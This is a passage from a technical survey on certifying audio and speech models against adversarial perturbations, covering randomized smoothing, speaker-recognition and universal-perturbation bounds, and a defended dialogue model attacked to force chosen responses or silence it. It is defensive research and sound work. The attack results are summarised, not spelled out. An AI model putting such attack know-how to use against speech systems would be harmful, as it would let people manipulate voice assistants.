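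Olivier and Raj say they computed no radii because a useful certificate needs tens of thousands of runs per sentence, more than their one graphics processor could handle. That is true of radii near 3σ, but they could probably have demonstrated a smaller one, since they had already run 100 copies of each utterance to test the majority vote. If all 100 fell within the tolerance, that would certify a radius of 1.5σ. For ten seconds of speech with noise at 12 dB, this radius corresponds to an SNR of about 60 dB. The faintest untargeted attack in their tests, at 35 dB, was about 18 times larger. More computing would therefore have produced certificates, but only for perturbations much smaller than the attacks they tried.

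### Certified speaker recognition

A system that picks a speaker from a list is a more natural candidate for smoothing because it has a fixed set of possible answers. *Study of Pre-processing Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Joshi, Villalba and colleagues, 2021) used smoothing on such a system as a purely empirical defence. Together, smoothing and a vocoder that resynthesized the speech raised average accuracy under adaptive attacks from 52% to 93%.

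*Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presented the first certificates for speaker recognition. It describes Olivier and Raj's work as showing that smoothing can "theoretically" certify speech recognition, which is a weaker claim than saying it can do so in practice.

Their systems reduce a recording to an embedding of length 1 and choose the enrolled speaker whose reference embedding is nearest. Each reference is the average of a few recordings, five by default. Instead of counting votes, Korzh and colleagues average the embeddings of the noisy copies. Call the average g(x), the nearest reference c₁ and the second nearest c₂. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(φ), with

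φ = 1/2 + ⟨g(x), c₁ − c₂⟩ / (2‖c₁ − c₂‖).

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results. The fraction therefore measures how much better the average embedding matches the nearest speaker than it matches the runner-up.

The experiments tested two networks, ECAPA and Pyannote, on three-second clips from 118 speakers. The networks had to distinguish these speakers from each other and from 1,000 others. Without noise, ECAPA identified 95.0% of clips correctly and Pyannote 88.3%. Certification used noise with σ = 0.01, up to 100,000 noisy copies of each clip, and a failure level of 0.001. Certifying one clip took about 30 seconds with Pyannote and two minutes with ECAPA.

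The paper presents certified accuracy only as curves, which at these settings end at radii of about 0.003 to 0.004. For speech with a root-mean-square amplitude of 0.05, a radius of 0.004 corresponds to an SNR of 69 dB. Larger noise extended the radius but reduced accuracy, and longer clips did somewhat better up to a certain length.

A radius of 0.004 is 0.4σ, about a tenth of the sampling ceiling of 3.81σ. Much of the shortfall comes from the formula. Even if the noise had no effect, so that g(x) equalled c₁, and the two nearest speakers' references were at right angles, φ would be 0.854 and the radius 1.05σ. The radius is smaller still when voices are similar or the noisy copies disagree.

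Ordinary smoothing doesn't have this limit. A system that names the nearest enrolled speaker is a classifier, so the original theorem covers it, and with the same noise and number of copies the radius could reach 0.038. Korzh and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary smoothing gave larger radii. They recommend their own method for systems that produce embeddings without class probabilities, but ordinary smoothing also works on those systems, because its theorem requires only the final answers. They mainly compare their method with an earlier one for averaged embeddings, which it beats by a small margin.

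The stated confidence also has a problem. To find the two nearest references, the program computes a confidence interval for the distance to every enrolled speaker, and each interval can fail with probability α. Korzh and colleagues give the chance of at least one failure as 1 − (1 − α)^(K+1) for K speakers. With 1,118 speakers and α at 0.001, that is 67%, so the guarantee could be wrong more often than right. The real failure rate is surely far lower, because the intervals are very cautious. Setting α near one in a million would bring the total back to about 0.1%. This should reduce certified accuracy very little, since it barely changed when they varied α between 0.01 and 0.0001.

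A certificate of this kind applies to only one recording. If the same person says the same words again, the new recording needs its own certificate, which may have a smaller radius. The method doesn't extend to verification, where the system compares one claimed speaker with a threshold, because the calculation requires a second-nearest speaker. It also doesn't address cloned voices, because they aren't small additions to a genuine recording.

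### From single recordings to universal perturbations

Certificates for single recordings also limit universal perturbations, and the argument takes only a few lines. Suppose that a smoothed model g answers a share c of the test inputs correctly with a certified radius of at least R. Choose any single perturbation δ with ‖δ‖ < R and add it to every input. On each input in the certified share, the answer remains what it was, which is correct. The model can therefore be wrong only on the others, so

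share of inputs on which g(x + δ) is wrong ≤ 1 − c.

A certificate's guarantee holds for every perturbation δ within the certified radius, however the attacker found it and however many recordings they used. It also covers attackers who make a different δ for each input, so it may underestimate robustness to universal attacks, which use the same δ for every input.

The model already gets some of the inputs in the share 1 − c wrong without an attack. If its accuracy without an attack is a, the perturbation can cause new mistakes on at most a − c of all inputs. With Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet figures, a universal perturbation smaller than 0.5 can make the smoothed model wrong on at most 51% of the images, and can cause new mistakes on at most 18% of the images.

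The bound extends from the test set to new speech from the same source, with a small allowance for chance. Whether an input has a certificate doesn't depend on δ, so the share of certified inputs can be estimated from a random sample like any other proportion. If 600 of 1,000 randomly chosen recordings are certified correct, the share among all such recordings is at least 57% with 95% confidence, and no universal perturbation within the radius can cause errors on more than 43% of them. The sampling behind each certificate requires a further small correction, because with α at 0.001 about one certificate in 1,000 may be false.

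A low certified accuracy doesn't mean that a damaging universal perturbation exists. For example, a model might take a single number as input and output "yes" above zero and "no" below it. If the two test inputs are +1, where "yes" is correct, and −1, where "no" is correct, each is at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Cohen and colleagues showed that for a linear boundary like this one, smoothing changes no answers and the theorem gives the exact distance to the boundary, so both inputs have a certified radius of 1.

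When R is 1.1, neither input has a certificate that large, so c is 0 and the bound allows a universal perturbation to cause errors on every input. But adding −1.1 moves the first input to −0.1, which is classified wrongly, and the second to −2.1, which is still classified correctly. Adding +1.1 does the reverse. No single perturbation of that size can cause errors on both inputs, so the true worst case is 50%, whereas an attacker who can choose a separate perturbation for each input can cause errors on both.

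The gap arises because the two inputs need perturbations in opposite directions, while a certified radius measures only distance. If the boundaries near different recordings all faced the same way, as in the geometric explanation of universal perturbations, one perturbation could move many recordings across them, and the bound of 1 − c might be nearly exact.

A tester who knows only what share of each recording's noisy copies got the same answer can't distinguish these cases. Different audio recordings are typically hundreds of σ apart, so their clouds of noisy copies don't overlap, and f's behavior near one recording doesn't restrict its behavior near another. The proof's worst-case flat boundary could therefore occur near every recording, always at right angles to the same δ. Such a model would fit all the vote counts, and a single perturbation slightly larger than R could change the answer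 for every recording whose radius is at most R. A tighter guarantee against universal perturbations has to use information about the network itself.

### Certifying universal perturbations directly

Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) were the first to do this for trained networks, in *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*. They worked with images and limited the largest change to any pixel, much as many universal audio attacks limit the peak of the added sound. Their method certifies the original network without using noise or voting, so the result for a given batch of images has no sampling error.

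It starts from the margin, which is the network's score for the correct class minus its score for a wrong one. The answer is right as long as every margin is positive. For image i and wrong class j, existing software can compute a vector aᵢⱼ and a number bᵢⱼ such that

margin of image i over class j ≥ ⟨aᵢⱼ, δ⟩ + bᵢⱼ

for every δ within the budget. It does this by enclosing each nonlinear step of the network between two straight lines and carrying these enclosures through the layers. A conventional certificate then takes the worst δ for each image separately. Zeng and colleagues keep δ as a common unknown and give all the inequalities to an optimization program, which finds the one δ that leaves the fewest images with only positive lower bounds. The share that remains is the certified accuracy against universal perturbations.

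In the example with two inputs, the margins are 1 + δ and 1 − δ. If δ can range from −1.1 to 1.1, either margin can become negative, so separate certificates cover neither input. But the margins always add up to 2, so they can't both be negative for the same δ, and the joint calculation certifies 50%.

The optimization stays manageable because it uses yes-or-no variables for each image and class but none for the network's individual neurons. Zeng and colleagues certified batches of 100 images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and averaged three runs. The budget is measured in steps on a pixel's 255-step brightness scale.

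| Network | Images | Budget | Separate certificates | Shared perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-4-layer | MNIST | 6 | 69.0% | 78.7% |
| Conv-4-layer | MNIST | 8 | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| Conv-4-layer, adversarially trained | MNIST | 32 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
| Conv-big | MNIST | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-2B, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | 3 | 28.7% | 33.0% |
| ResNet-4B, adversarially trained | CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0% | 0% |

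Requiring the same perturbation for every image raised the certified accuracy by up to about 13 percentage points. For Conv-big and ResNet-4B, the gain was at most four points at smaller budgets and zero at the budgets in the table, probably because the enclosures were so loose there that some δ made the lower bounds fail for every image. Zeng and colleagues also ran three universal attacks on adversarially trained MNIST networks, and accuracy under attack never fell below the certified figure, as the theory requires.

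A bound for 100 images doesn't necessarily hold for new ones, because the worst δ for a batch depends on which images are in it. Zeng and colleagues therefore consider the δ that lowers accuracy most across the whole population. This δ is fixed before the batch is drawn, so the network's accuracy under it differs between the batch and the population only by sampling error. The bound computed for the batch covers every δ within the budget, including this one. Subtracting a small allowance for sampling error, which shrinks as the batch grows, therefore gives a bound for the population. With 1,000 images and a budget of 6, they could state with 90% confidence that no universal perturbation would bring the Conv-4-layer network's accuracy below 84.73%.

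*Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) applies the same idea to training. Earlier certified training minimizes the loss when each input has its own worst perturbation. This method instead uses an upper bound on the loss when all inputs share one perturbation. An attacker limited to a shared perturbation is weaker, so training against it should reduce ordinary accuracy less. The paper's abstract reports this result across several datasets and network designs.

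Nobody seems to have applied this work to audio. Zeng and colleagues tested only images, and Korzh and colleagues certified each recording separately. Extending it to a small network that recognizes one-second commands looks feasible, since such a network is similar to an image classifier and the peak limit carries over unchanged. Extending it to a full recognizer is much harder because the recognizer is far larger than Conv-big and ResNet-4B, which already lost every certificate at the larger budgets. It also produces its transcript one token at a time, so an early change affects everything that follows. For those systems, the only proven limit on universal perturbations would be the 1 − c from separate certificates, and nobody has yet published c for a speech recognizer that produces whole sentences.

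## Which perturbations a certificate covers

Randomized smoothing protects a recording against every added sound whose norm is below the certified radius. Moving the microphone or turning up the volume usually changes the recording by far more than that radius. Whether a certificate is useful in a real room therefore depends on which changes it covers. That depends first on where in the system the defender adds the smoothing noise.

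### Noise in the waveform, in the spectrogram or before clipping

A keyword recognizer typically adjusts the volume of a recording, computes a log-mel spectrogram and passes it to a network. In June 2026, Park and colleagues showed that defenders can add the smoothing noise at several of these stages, and that each choice gives a valid certificate about something different. They compared three:

- Noise added to the waveform gives the usual certificate against added sounds.
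- Noise added to the spectrogram gives a certificate for changes to the spectrogram's entries. No fixed formula converts its radius into a radius for the waveform, because a faint sound can change an entry greatly where the recording is silent and hardly at all where it is loud.
- Noise added to the waveform before a further step, such as clipping (cutting off samples beyond a maximum), gives a certificate for the same added sounds as in the first case. But it applies to the network and the clipping together, not to the network alone.

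They tested one network design on Speech Commands, a public set of one-second keyword recordings, and on ESC-50, a set of five-second environmental sounds. They scaled every clip to a root-mean-square amplitude of 1 and classified 10,000 noisy copies of each. The table gives their results for noise in the waveform. "Certified" is the share of test clips that the smoothed network classified correctly with a radius above zero. The SNR is for a perturbation at the median radius, so a lower value means a stronger certificate.

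| Noise σ | Median radius, both datasets | Keywords certified | Keywords, median SNR | Environmental sounds certified | Environmental sounds, median SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0025 | 0.008 | 92.25% | 84.0 dB | 68.70% | 91.0 dB |
| 0.005 | 0.016 | 92.55% | 78.0 dB | 68.53% | 85.0 dB |
| 0.01 | 0.032 | 92.65% | 71.9 dB | 68.17% | 78.9 dB |
| 0.02 | 0.064 | 92.10% | 65.9 dB | 65.53% | 72.9 dB |

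The two datasets have the same median radius in every row because it is at the sampling ceiling, 3.2σ for 10,000 copies. The network gave the same answer for every copy of the median clip, so the radius depends more on the number of copies and the choice of σ than on the network or the sounds. Park and colleagues attribute the 7 dB difference in SNR to different waveform energies. Since every clip has the same average power, that difference comes entirely from clip length. Five seconds of sound has √5 times the norm of one second, a difference of 7 dB.

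The noise was also mild, 34 dB below the speech even at σ = 0.02. The network certified almost as many keywords at that level as at one eighth of it. Louder noise would probably have given larger radii with little loss of certified keywords, so 65.9 dB isn't the limit for this network.

With noise in the spectrogram, also at σ = 0.02, the certified share was 68.42% for environmental sounds and 91.59% for keywords. These shares aren't directly comparable with the waveform results in the last row of the table, because 0.02 is a step in logarithmic energy for the spectrogram and in amplitude for the waveform. The spectrogram's share for environmental sounds is 2.9 points higher, but that difference is no larger than the spread reported for the waveform result (±2.95).

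Clipping had a bigger effect. At σ = 0.0025, clipping the noisy waveform to the range from −1 to 1 lowered the certified share from 92.25% to 80.05% for keywords and from 68.70% to 53.70% for environmental sounds. The clipped keyword recordings differed from the originals by about 272 times the norm of the noise. Park and colleagues conclude from this that clipping changes the set of certified perturbations, although they correctly explain in their theoretical section that the set stays the same and the certified system changes.

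The factor of 272 comes more from the volume setting than from smoothing. At a root-mean-square amplitude of 1, speech has many samples beyond ±1, so clipping removes a large part of the speech itself. The noise had 1/400 of the speech's norm, so a change 272 times as large as the noise is 68% of the speech's norm. In an ordinary audio file, where speech stays well within ±1, clipping would change almost nothing after faint noise was added.

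Their factor of 351 for peak normalization has a similar explanation. In the printed formula, this step restores the recording's original peak, which would change the recording by only a few times the noise. One would expect a factor of 351 if the program had instead scaled each clip to a peak of 1, making it about eight times quieter.

The main recommendation is that every audio certificate should state what the noise was added to, what happened to the signal afterwards, how the volume was set, and how large the radius is relative to the signal. Volume matters because doubling every sample of a recording while certifying the same radius raises the SNR by 6 dB, so the certificate covers perturbations only half as large relative to the speech. Clipping inside the certified system is reasonable if the finished product clips its input in the same way.

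### A delay of one sample

At 65.9 dB, the largest median radius for keywords is about 1/1,980 of the speech's norm. Suppose the recording is a 500 Hz tone, a frequency at which speech is often strong, and it arrives one sample late. At 16,000 samples per second, one cycle of the tone lasts 32 samples, so the delay shifts it by φ = 2π/32, or 0.196 radians. Subtracting the original tone from the delayed one leaves another tone, whose amplitude relative to the original is

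2 sin(φ/2) = 0.196.

Shifting the 500 Hz tone by one sample gives an SNR of about 14 dB, a change some 390 times larger than the median radius. Moving the microphone back about 2 cm is enough to cause this shift, because sound travels that far between two samples. For a 100 Hz tone, near the pitch of a deep voice, the change is still almost 80 times larger than the median radius. For the 500 Hz tone, the certificate covers a microphone movement of about a twentieth of a millimetre.

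An echo has a larger effect. A single echo at half the amplitude of the direct sound adds a delayed copy with half the norm, which is about 6 dB below the direct sound and nearly 1,000 times the median radius. An echo would have to be 66 dB quieter than the direct sound to fall within that radius, but the sound in a room fades by only 60 dB over the full reverberation time.

These changes may well leave the recognizer's answer the same, but the certificate doesn't establish whether they do. A one-sample delay hardly alters a spectrogram computed from windows of 400 samples. Echoes are often harmless too. In *RIR-Mega-Speech*, Goswami (2026) tested Whisper small on 1,500 utterances with and without simulated reverberation, and the WER rose only from 5.20% to 7.70%. This average over utterances and rooms can't replace a guarantee, but it shows that a change far outside a certified set can still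 do little damage.

Increasing σ can't solve the problem. With 10,000 noisy copies, a radius large enough to cover the one-sample delay would require noise almost eight times as strong as the speech, and the recognizer would have to give the same answer on every copy. Korzh and colleagues' speaker-recognition certificates have the same limitation because they also cover only added sounds of limited norm. Any additive certificate has this limitation when an attacker resynthesizes the whole recording, as in Liao and colleagues' feature-vocoder attack.

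### Certifying the setting of a transformation

A volume change can alter every sample in a recording, but one number describes it completely. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) uses similarly simple descriptions of changes such as blurring, shifting and rotation to certify image classifiers against them. These changes are too large for ordinary certificates to cover, but they can greatly reduce accuracy. For example, random brightness changes of up to 40% lowered one ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

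In this method, the defender doesn't add noise to the input. The program applies the transformation many times with randomly chosen settings and takes a majority vote. Write φ(x, α) for the input x after a transformation with setting α. The simplest case is a transformation whose settings add up:

φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, α + β).

If the attacker uses the setting α and the defender then applies a random setting β, the network receives x with the setting α + β. The attack has only moved the centre of the random settings by α, so the smoothing theorem applies to settings as it did to samples. If the random settings have a standard deviation of σ and the network gives one answer with probability at least p, that answer is safe for every |α| < σΦ⁻¹(p), regardless of how large the change to x is.

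Blurs add up in this way when measured by the square of their width. Image shifts do too if the program fills the empty border with a reflection of the image. Shifts that leave a black border don't, but an image has a limited number of possible shifts, so the defender can test them all.

Rotation is harder to certify because rotating an image twice by 15 degrees gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30, since the computer has to estimate new pixel values each time. Li and colleagues tested many angles, certified each rotated image against small additive changes, and proved that these certificates also covered the angles in between. On ImageNet, 30.4% of images had a certified correct answer for every rotation up to 30 degrees in either direction. *GSmooth* (2022) extended the approach to more general transformations, and *General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues,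 2023) certified combinations of several transformations, again for images.

The only audio version seems to be a volume experiment in the appendix of *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020). Changing the volume by β decibels multiplies every sample by 10^(β/20), and the decibel values of successive changes add up. The experiment used 100 recordings of spoken commands and smoothed the network with random volume changes that had a standard deviation of 3 dB. Without smoothing, the network classified 93 recordings correctly. The smoothed network was certified correct on 92 recordings for volume changes of up to 1 dB, 89 for up to 2 dB, 83 for up to 3 dB and 69 for up to 4 dB.

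The paper describes these limits as ±1.12 to ±1.58 dB, but those numbers are the amplitude factors for 1 to 4 dB. The 4 dB result also appears to lie outside the ±3 dB range for which the researchers estimated rounding errors, so the first three figures are safer to rely on.

Turning a recording up by 3 dB changes it by 41% of its norm, about 800 times the median radius that Park and colleagues certified. The volume certificate can cover a change this large because it covers only louder and quieter versions of the same recording, plus a small allowance for rounding. It fails if the amplified samples exceed the range the file can store, because clipping destroys information. The practical benefit is small, since a recognizer that first adjusts every recording to the same loudness ignores volume changes of any size, as long as nothing clips.

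### Could echoes be a setting?

A transformation certificate applies to a room only if the room's effect belongs to a family whose settings combine in a known way. Delays combine this way if there is enough silence around the speech. Equalizer settings do too, because when one equalizer follows another, their changes in decibels add up in each frequency band.

A defender could therefore certify a recognizer against loudspeakers that alter the balance of frequencies by smoothing over random equalizer settings. Suppose the equalizer has ten bands and the loudspeaker is off by 3 dB in each. Its distance from a flat response is then 3√10, or about 9.5 dB. If the random settings have a standard deviation of 3 dB per band and the defender tests 10,000 randomly equalized copies, the largest distance that can be certified is 9.6 dB. This just covers the loudspeaker, provided the recognizer gives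 the same answer for every copy.

Reverberation times don't simply add up. Playing a recording from one room in a second room produces echoes of echoes, but two rooms with reverberation times of 0.3 seconds don't act like one room with 0.6. The defender could treat the whole impulse response as the setting, but it consists of thousands of numbers, and the responses at two positions in the same room can be far apart, as two slightly shifted waveforms are. Nobody seems to have published a transformation certificate for reverberation.

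A simpler option is to certify only a fixed list of rooms and positions. With 1,000 measured impulse responses, for example, the defender can apply each one to the recording, run the recognizer and check the output, as with the shifted images. That would guarantee the result for that recording in those rooms and positions with no background noise, but not for a position a few centimetres away.

### Certificates inside the network

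A network may turn two very different waveforms of the same sentence into similar internal features, so a certificate on those features could cover large changes to the waveform. *Convex Low-resource Accent-Robust Language Detection in Speech Recognition* (Feng, Tan and Pilanci, 2026) certifies a small classifier that identifies the spoken language. The classifier's input is a single vector h, the average of a speech recognizer's encoder output over the utterance.

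The classifier gives each language a score, and the margin is the winning score minus the next highest. The training method also yields a number B, such that moving h by a distance d can't change any score by more than Bd. In the worst case the winner loses Bd and the runner-up gains as much, so the answer is safe for every change to h smaller than

margin / (2B).

If the margin is 4 and B is 10, for example, the radius is 0.2. This guarantee has no failure probability because it doesn't involve votes or random sampling. It covers every vector within that radius of h, including any that a room might produce. But to apply it to a room, the defender has to assume or prove that the room moves h by less than the radius.

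One way to prove it is to find a limit L, called a Lipschitz constant, on how much the encoder can amplify any change. Dividing the radius for h by L gives a radius for the waveform. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) explains how such limits lead directly to certificates. Limits for deep networks tend to be very loose. If each of 12 layers can at most double a change, the combined limit is 4,096, even if no real sound comes close to the maximum in every layer. In the example, the radius would shrink from 0.2 to about 0.00005. Feng and colleagues call such limits potentially "highly pessimistic" and treat the resulting audio certificates only as conservative diagnostics.

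This conversion also brings the certificate back to covering only small added sounds, which excludes most of what rooms do to a recording. Measuring how far a particular room moves h doesn't help much either, because the tester has to run the encoder on the recording from that room, and could just as easily run the classifier and check whether its output changes.

In ordinary tests on five languages with 24 accents, the classifier raised Whisper small's language detection accuracy from 71.5% to 97.2%. The certificate doesn't explain that improvement, because it doesn't limit how far an accent moves h.

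Waveforms and features can be connected more precisely by following the whole set of possible waveforms through each step of the calculation. *Scalable Polyhedral Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) did this for small networks that recognize single spoken words, including the steps that compute the mel spectrogram. For perturbations at −80 dB, the method verified 70% of the inputs, but only 20% when the researchers replaced its bounds for squares and logarithms with simple upper and lower limits. This approach certifies the waveform itself, but only against very faint perturbations.

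Smoothing a dialogue model's internal representation gives a similar result. Shamsaie and Modarressi report a radius of 0.616 at σ = 0.25, the largest that 1,000 noisy runs can certify at that σ. They equate this radius to added sound about 26 dB below the masking threshold, which is fainter than any attack in their main tests.

### Random rooms instead of the worst room

A weaker guarantee can cover real echoes. In *Probabilistic Verification of Voice Anti-Spoofing Models*, Kushnir, Kozodae and colleagues (2026) studied a network that distinguishes genuine from synthetic speech. Their certificate puts an upper limit on the probability that a randomly chosen transformation of a recording changes the network's answer, so the network may still fail on some transformations.

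Let Z be the score, between 0 and 1, that the network gives the correct answer after a random transformation. The network makes a mistake when Z is below one half. For any negative number t,

P[Z < 1/2] ≤ E[exp(t(Z − 1/2))].

The inequality holds because the exponential is never negative and is greater than 1 whenever the network makes a mistake. Kushnir and colleagues estimated the average on the right-hand side by applying thousands of random transformations, usually 20,000, to each recording. They split these into batches, took the highest batch average and increased it by about 11% as a safety margin. The table shows the share of 300 recordings for which they could certify an error probability below 1% or below 5%, at a stated confidence of 99.9999%.

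| Random transformation | Below 1% | Below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Volume change, −10 to +10 dB | 98.7% | 98.7% |
| Volume change, −10 to +20 dB | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Removing frequencies above 2.5–3 kHz | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Background noise, SNR 15–30 dB | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| Room impulse response from a public collection | 8.7% | 11.0% |

A recording counts as certified only if the limit is low enough and the calculation behind it is reliable enough. For the room responses, the estimated chance that the calculation was wrong averaged 24%, far above the permitted level. Many recordings may have failed for that reason, so the low figures for rooms don't necessarily mean that echoes fool the network. Kushnir and colleagues acknowledge that it can be difficult to tell a cautious estimate from a fragile network.

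Counting errors directly would help. If the network gave the right answer for all 20,000 random rooms, its true error probability would be below 0.07% at the same confidence, without any exponentials. If it gave the wrong answer for 2,000 of them, the problem would clearly be the network itself.

In their strictest results, they certify an error probability below 1 in 100,000 for 98.7% of recordings under the smaller volume change and for 8.0% under room responses. Counting errors in 20,000 random draws can't by itself justify such a low limit at such high confidence. If one transformation in 10,000 caused a mistake, that many draws would miss it about 14% of the time. Their calculation also relies on an approximation designed for normally distributed data, and a network's rare failures need not follow a normal distribution.

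These limits apply only if the rooms where people use the system resemble those in the collection. A 5% limit could also mean that the network always fails in one room out of 20. And the certificate assumes that the loudspeaker is placed at random, but an attacker can choose its position.

### A worst-case sound in a random room

A defender could combine the two kinds of guarantee by drawing rooms at random, computing the recording that each room would give of an utterance, and certifying each recording against added sound. The recordings would already include the echoes of the speech, so the radius would have to cover only the attack as it arrives at the microphone. If 59 randomly drawn rooms all gave a certificate at the chosen radius, the defender could say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of rooms drawn the same way would too, apart from the small probability that the certificates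 themselves fail.

Such a certificate would protect against the worst sound in most rooms, whatever path it took to the microphone. The certified system would have to include any automatic volume control or noise suppression in the device, and the smoothing noise would have to be added before those steps, because they can change how the speech and the attack combine.

The radius would still be too small. At 65.9 dB, an attack would have to reach the microphone about 36 dB below the background noise of a quiet room, based on Gong and colleagues' figure for normal speech. Most attacks that researchers have played through loudspeakers were far louder.

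## Comparing certified accuracy with attack success

A system's true robustness lies between a certified accuracy and an accuracy under attack only if both figures describe the same system, recordings, perturbations and kind of error. Published comparisons often fail to meet at least one of these conditions.

### Three shares of the same recordings

Choose a system, a collection of test recordings, a set B of allowed perturbations and a rule for what counts as a correct answer. Then define three shares of the recordings:

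- The certified accuracy, C, is the share with a correct answer and a certificate that covers all of B.
- The worst-case accuracy, W, is the share whose answer stays correct under every perturbation in B.
- The accuracy under attack, A, is the share whose answer stays correct under the perturbation that a particular attack picked from B.

For any attack,

C ≤ W ≤ A.

If a recording has a correct answer and a valid certificate, no perturbation in B changes that answer, so the recording also counts towards W. If its answer stays correct under every perturbation in B, it stays correct under the one used in the attack, so the recording counts towards A too. Nobody can measure W directly, because B contains too many sounds to try, but it lies between C and A. For a universal attack, the accuracy under the worst single sound lies between W and A.

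The argument applies to each recording, so testers can run a stricter check by comparing results for individual recordings instead of percentages. Even if C is 50% and A is 60%, which satisfies the inequality, a recording's certificate is false if the attack changed the answer using a perturbation in B. Randomized smoothing allows a small rate of false certificates, which is why Cohen and colleagues call their published figures "approximate" certified accuracy.

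*Is Certifying ℓₚ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) proves that C ≤ A for a whole population of inputs and for any attacker who stays within a given norm bound. The proof also assumes that the perturbation doesn't change the correct answer. A perturbation that made people hear "on" instead of "off" would violate this assumption, because the certificate would then protect an answer that had become wrong. This isn't a realistic concern at the radii certified for audio so far.

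### When the inequality seems to fail

*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) makes the comparison properly, with images. It limits how much each layer of a network can amplify a change, which yields a certificate without noise or voting, so the certified network is the same as the network in use. It then measures A at the same budgets with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table gives results for small colour photographs, with the perturbation norm in steps of the 255-step brightness scale.

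| Budget | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 points |
| 72 | 55.3% | 69.7% | 14.4 points |
| 108 | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 points |

At a budget of 108, the worst-case accuracy on these images lies between 40.4% and 62.6%. It is unclear from these figures whether the certificates are too cautious or the attacks are too weak.

The results for a larger version of the network are consistent with the rule, even though its certified accuracy was 70.6% at a budget of 36 and its accuracy under another attack was only 68.8%. That attack had a budget about three times as large. It could change each of an image's 3,072 colour values by two steps, which adds up to a norm of 2√3,072, or about 111 steps. Certified accuracy was 42.5% at 108 steps and can't be higher at 111, so the accuracy under attack was above the certified accuracy for the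 same budget.

Comparisons can also mislead when the two measures have different denominators. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) measures resistance to attack only on inputs that the system classified correctly before the attack, while its certified accuracy counts every input. If a system classifies 80% of inputs correctly and an attack changes a quarter of those to errors, its resistance is 75%, but A, its accuracy under attack over all inputs, is only 60%. A certified accuracy of 65% would look compatible with the 75%, but it contradicts the 60%, so there would have to be a mistake somewhere. The paper acknowledges this mismatch, along with a difference in norms, and calls its comparison "a consistency check, not a proof".

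Even when certified accuracy and attack success are properly matched, the gap between them can have several causes. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) attributes part of it to the cautious estimates that smoothing needs, and proposes larger certified radii for networks whose output is known to change gradually. Weak attacks also contribute. In *Randomized Smoothing under Attack* (2022), Maho, Furon and Le Merrer attacked smoothed image classifiers and needed perturbations at least 30 times larger than the certified radii. But their attacks used only the classifier's answers and searched for the point where the answer changes, which is hard to find when the answer varies from one query to the next. Using fewer noisy copies made the classifier harder to attack, even though it would shrink any certified radius, so some of the apparent robustness came from varying answers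 disrupting the search.

### A dialogue model in two versions

Shamsaie and Modarressi report both kinds of evidence for speech in their September 2026 study of a full-duplex dialogue model. The model's encoder turns the user's audio into 12.5 vectors per second, each with 512 numbers. A quantizer replaces each vector with entries from fixed codebooks. The rest of the model receives only those codes, so every attack has to work by changing them.

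During training, the defence adds noise to the waveform and to the vectors. The waveform noise follows the shape of the masking threshold, and the vector noise follows the vectors' usual variation around each codebook entry. Training penalizes the model when this noise changes the probabilities of its responses. Because the defence never computes an attack, training takes about 1.4 times as long as usual, compared with 3.4 times for adversarial training.

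The resulting weights can run in two ways. The deployed version processes the audio once, without added noise. The smoothed version adds noise to the vectors 1,000 times and returns the most common type of response. It keeps the shape of the noise fixed for each certificate because the smoothing theorem requires the same noise before and after an attack.

Shamsaie and Modarressi attacked the deployed version with full knowledge of the defence, taking 1,000 optimization steps from each of five starting points. The table shows attack success at the threshold of audibility.

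| Attacker's goal | Undefended | Adversarial training | New defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force a chosen response | 91.7% | 19.4% | 8.3% |
| Silence the model | 88.4% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Force a chosen response, simulated rooms | 46.3% | 9.6% | 4.7% |

A language model judged whether the forced responses matched the attacker's choice. Silencing attacks were scored without a judge, and counted as successful if the attacked model was active in less than 5% of time frames over ten seconds. Success fell steeply on both measures, so judging errors can't explain the improvement.

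Attack success against the defended model stayed below 9% at every budget from −20 to 0 dB, but Shamsaie and Modarressi did not try louder perturbations to check that the search works on this model.

The last row comes from a software simulation of 120 rooms with background voices added, not from attacks played aloud. The defence removed about 90% of the attack's successes in this simulation and 91% in the purely digital test, so the drop from 8.3% to 4.7% mostly reflects the rooms, which weaken the attack with or without the defence. Results from real playback can be very different, as with Ettenhofer and colleagues' attack, whose success rate fell from 86% in simulation to zero in an office.

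The smoothed version certified 47.0% of decisions at a radius of 0.5, measured in the space of the vectors. To relate that space to sound, Shamsaie and Modarressi estimated how much the encoder amplifies small changes to 10,000 five-second segments. The median amplification was 2.4 and the 95th percentile was 3.7. Dividing the largest possible radius, 0.616, by 3.7 gives a waveform radius of about 0.17, from which they get their figure of 26 dB below the masking threshold. By the same conversion, a radius of 0.5 is about 28 dB below it. They rightly call the conversion heuristic, because one segment in 20 had an amplification above 3.7 and the estimates hold only close to each recording.

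The radius of 0.5 may also guarantee less than it seems to. The noise is stronger in some directions than in others, so the certified set is an ellipsoid. For a sphere of radius 0.5 to fit inside, the noise variance in the weakest direction would have to be at least 66% of the average, even if all 1,000 runs agreed. Shamsaie and Modarressi describe the variation as strongly uneven. If 0.5 is a scaled radius of the ellipsoid and not the radius of a sphere, the certificate is limited to even fainter sounds in the directions where the noise is weakest.

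### Why the answer isn't "between 47% and 91.7%"

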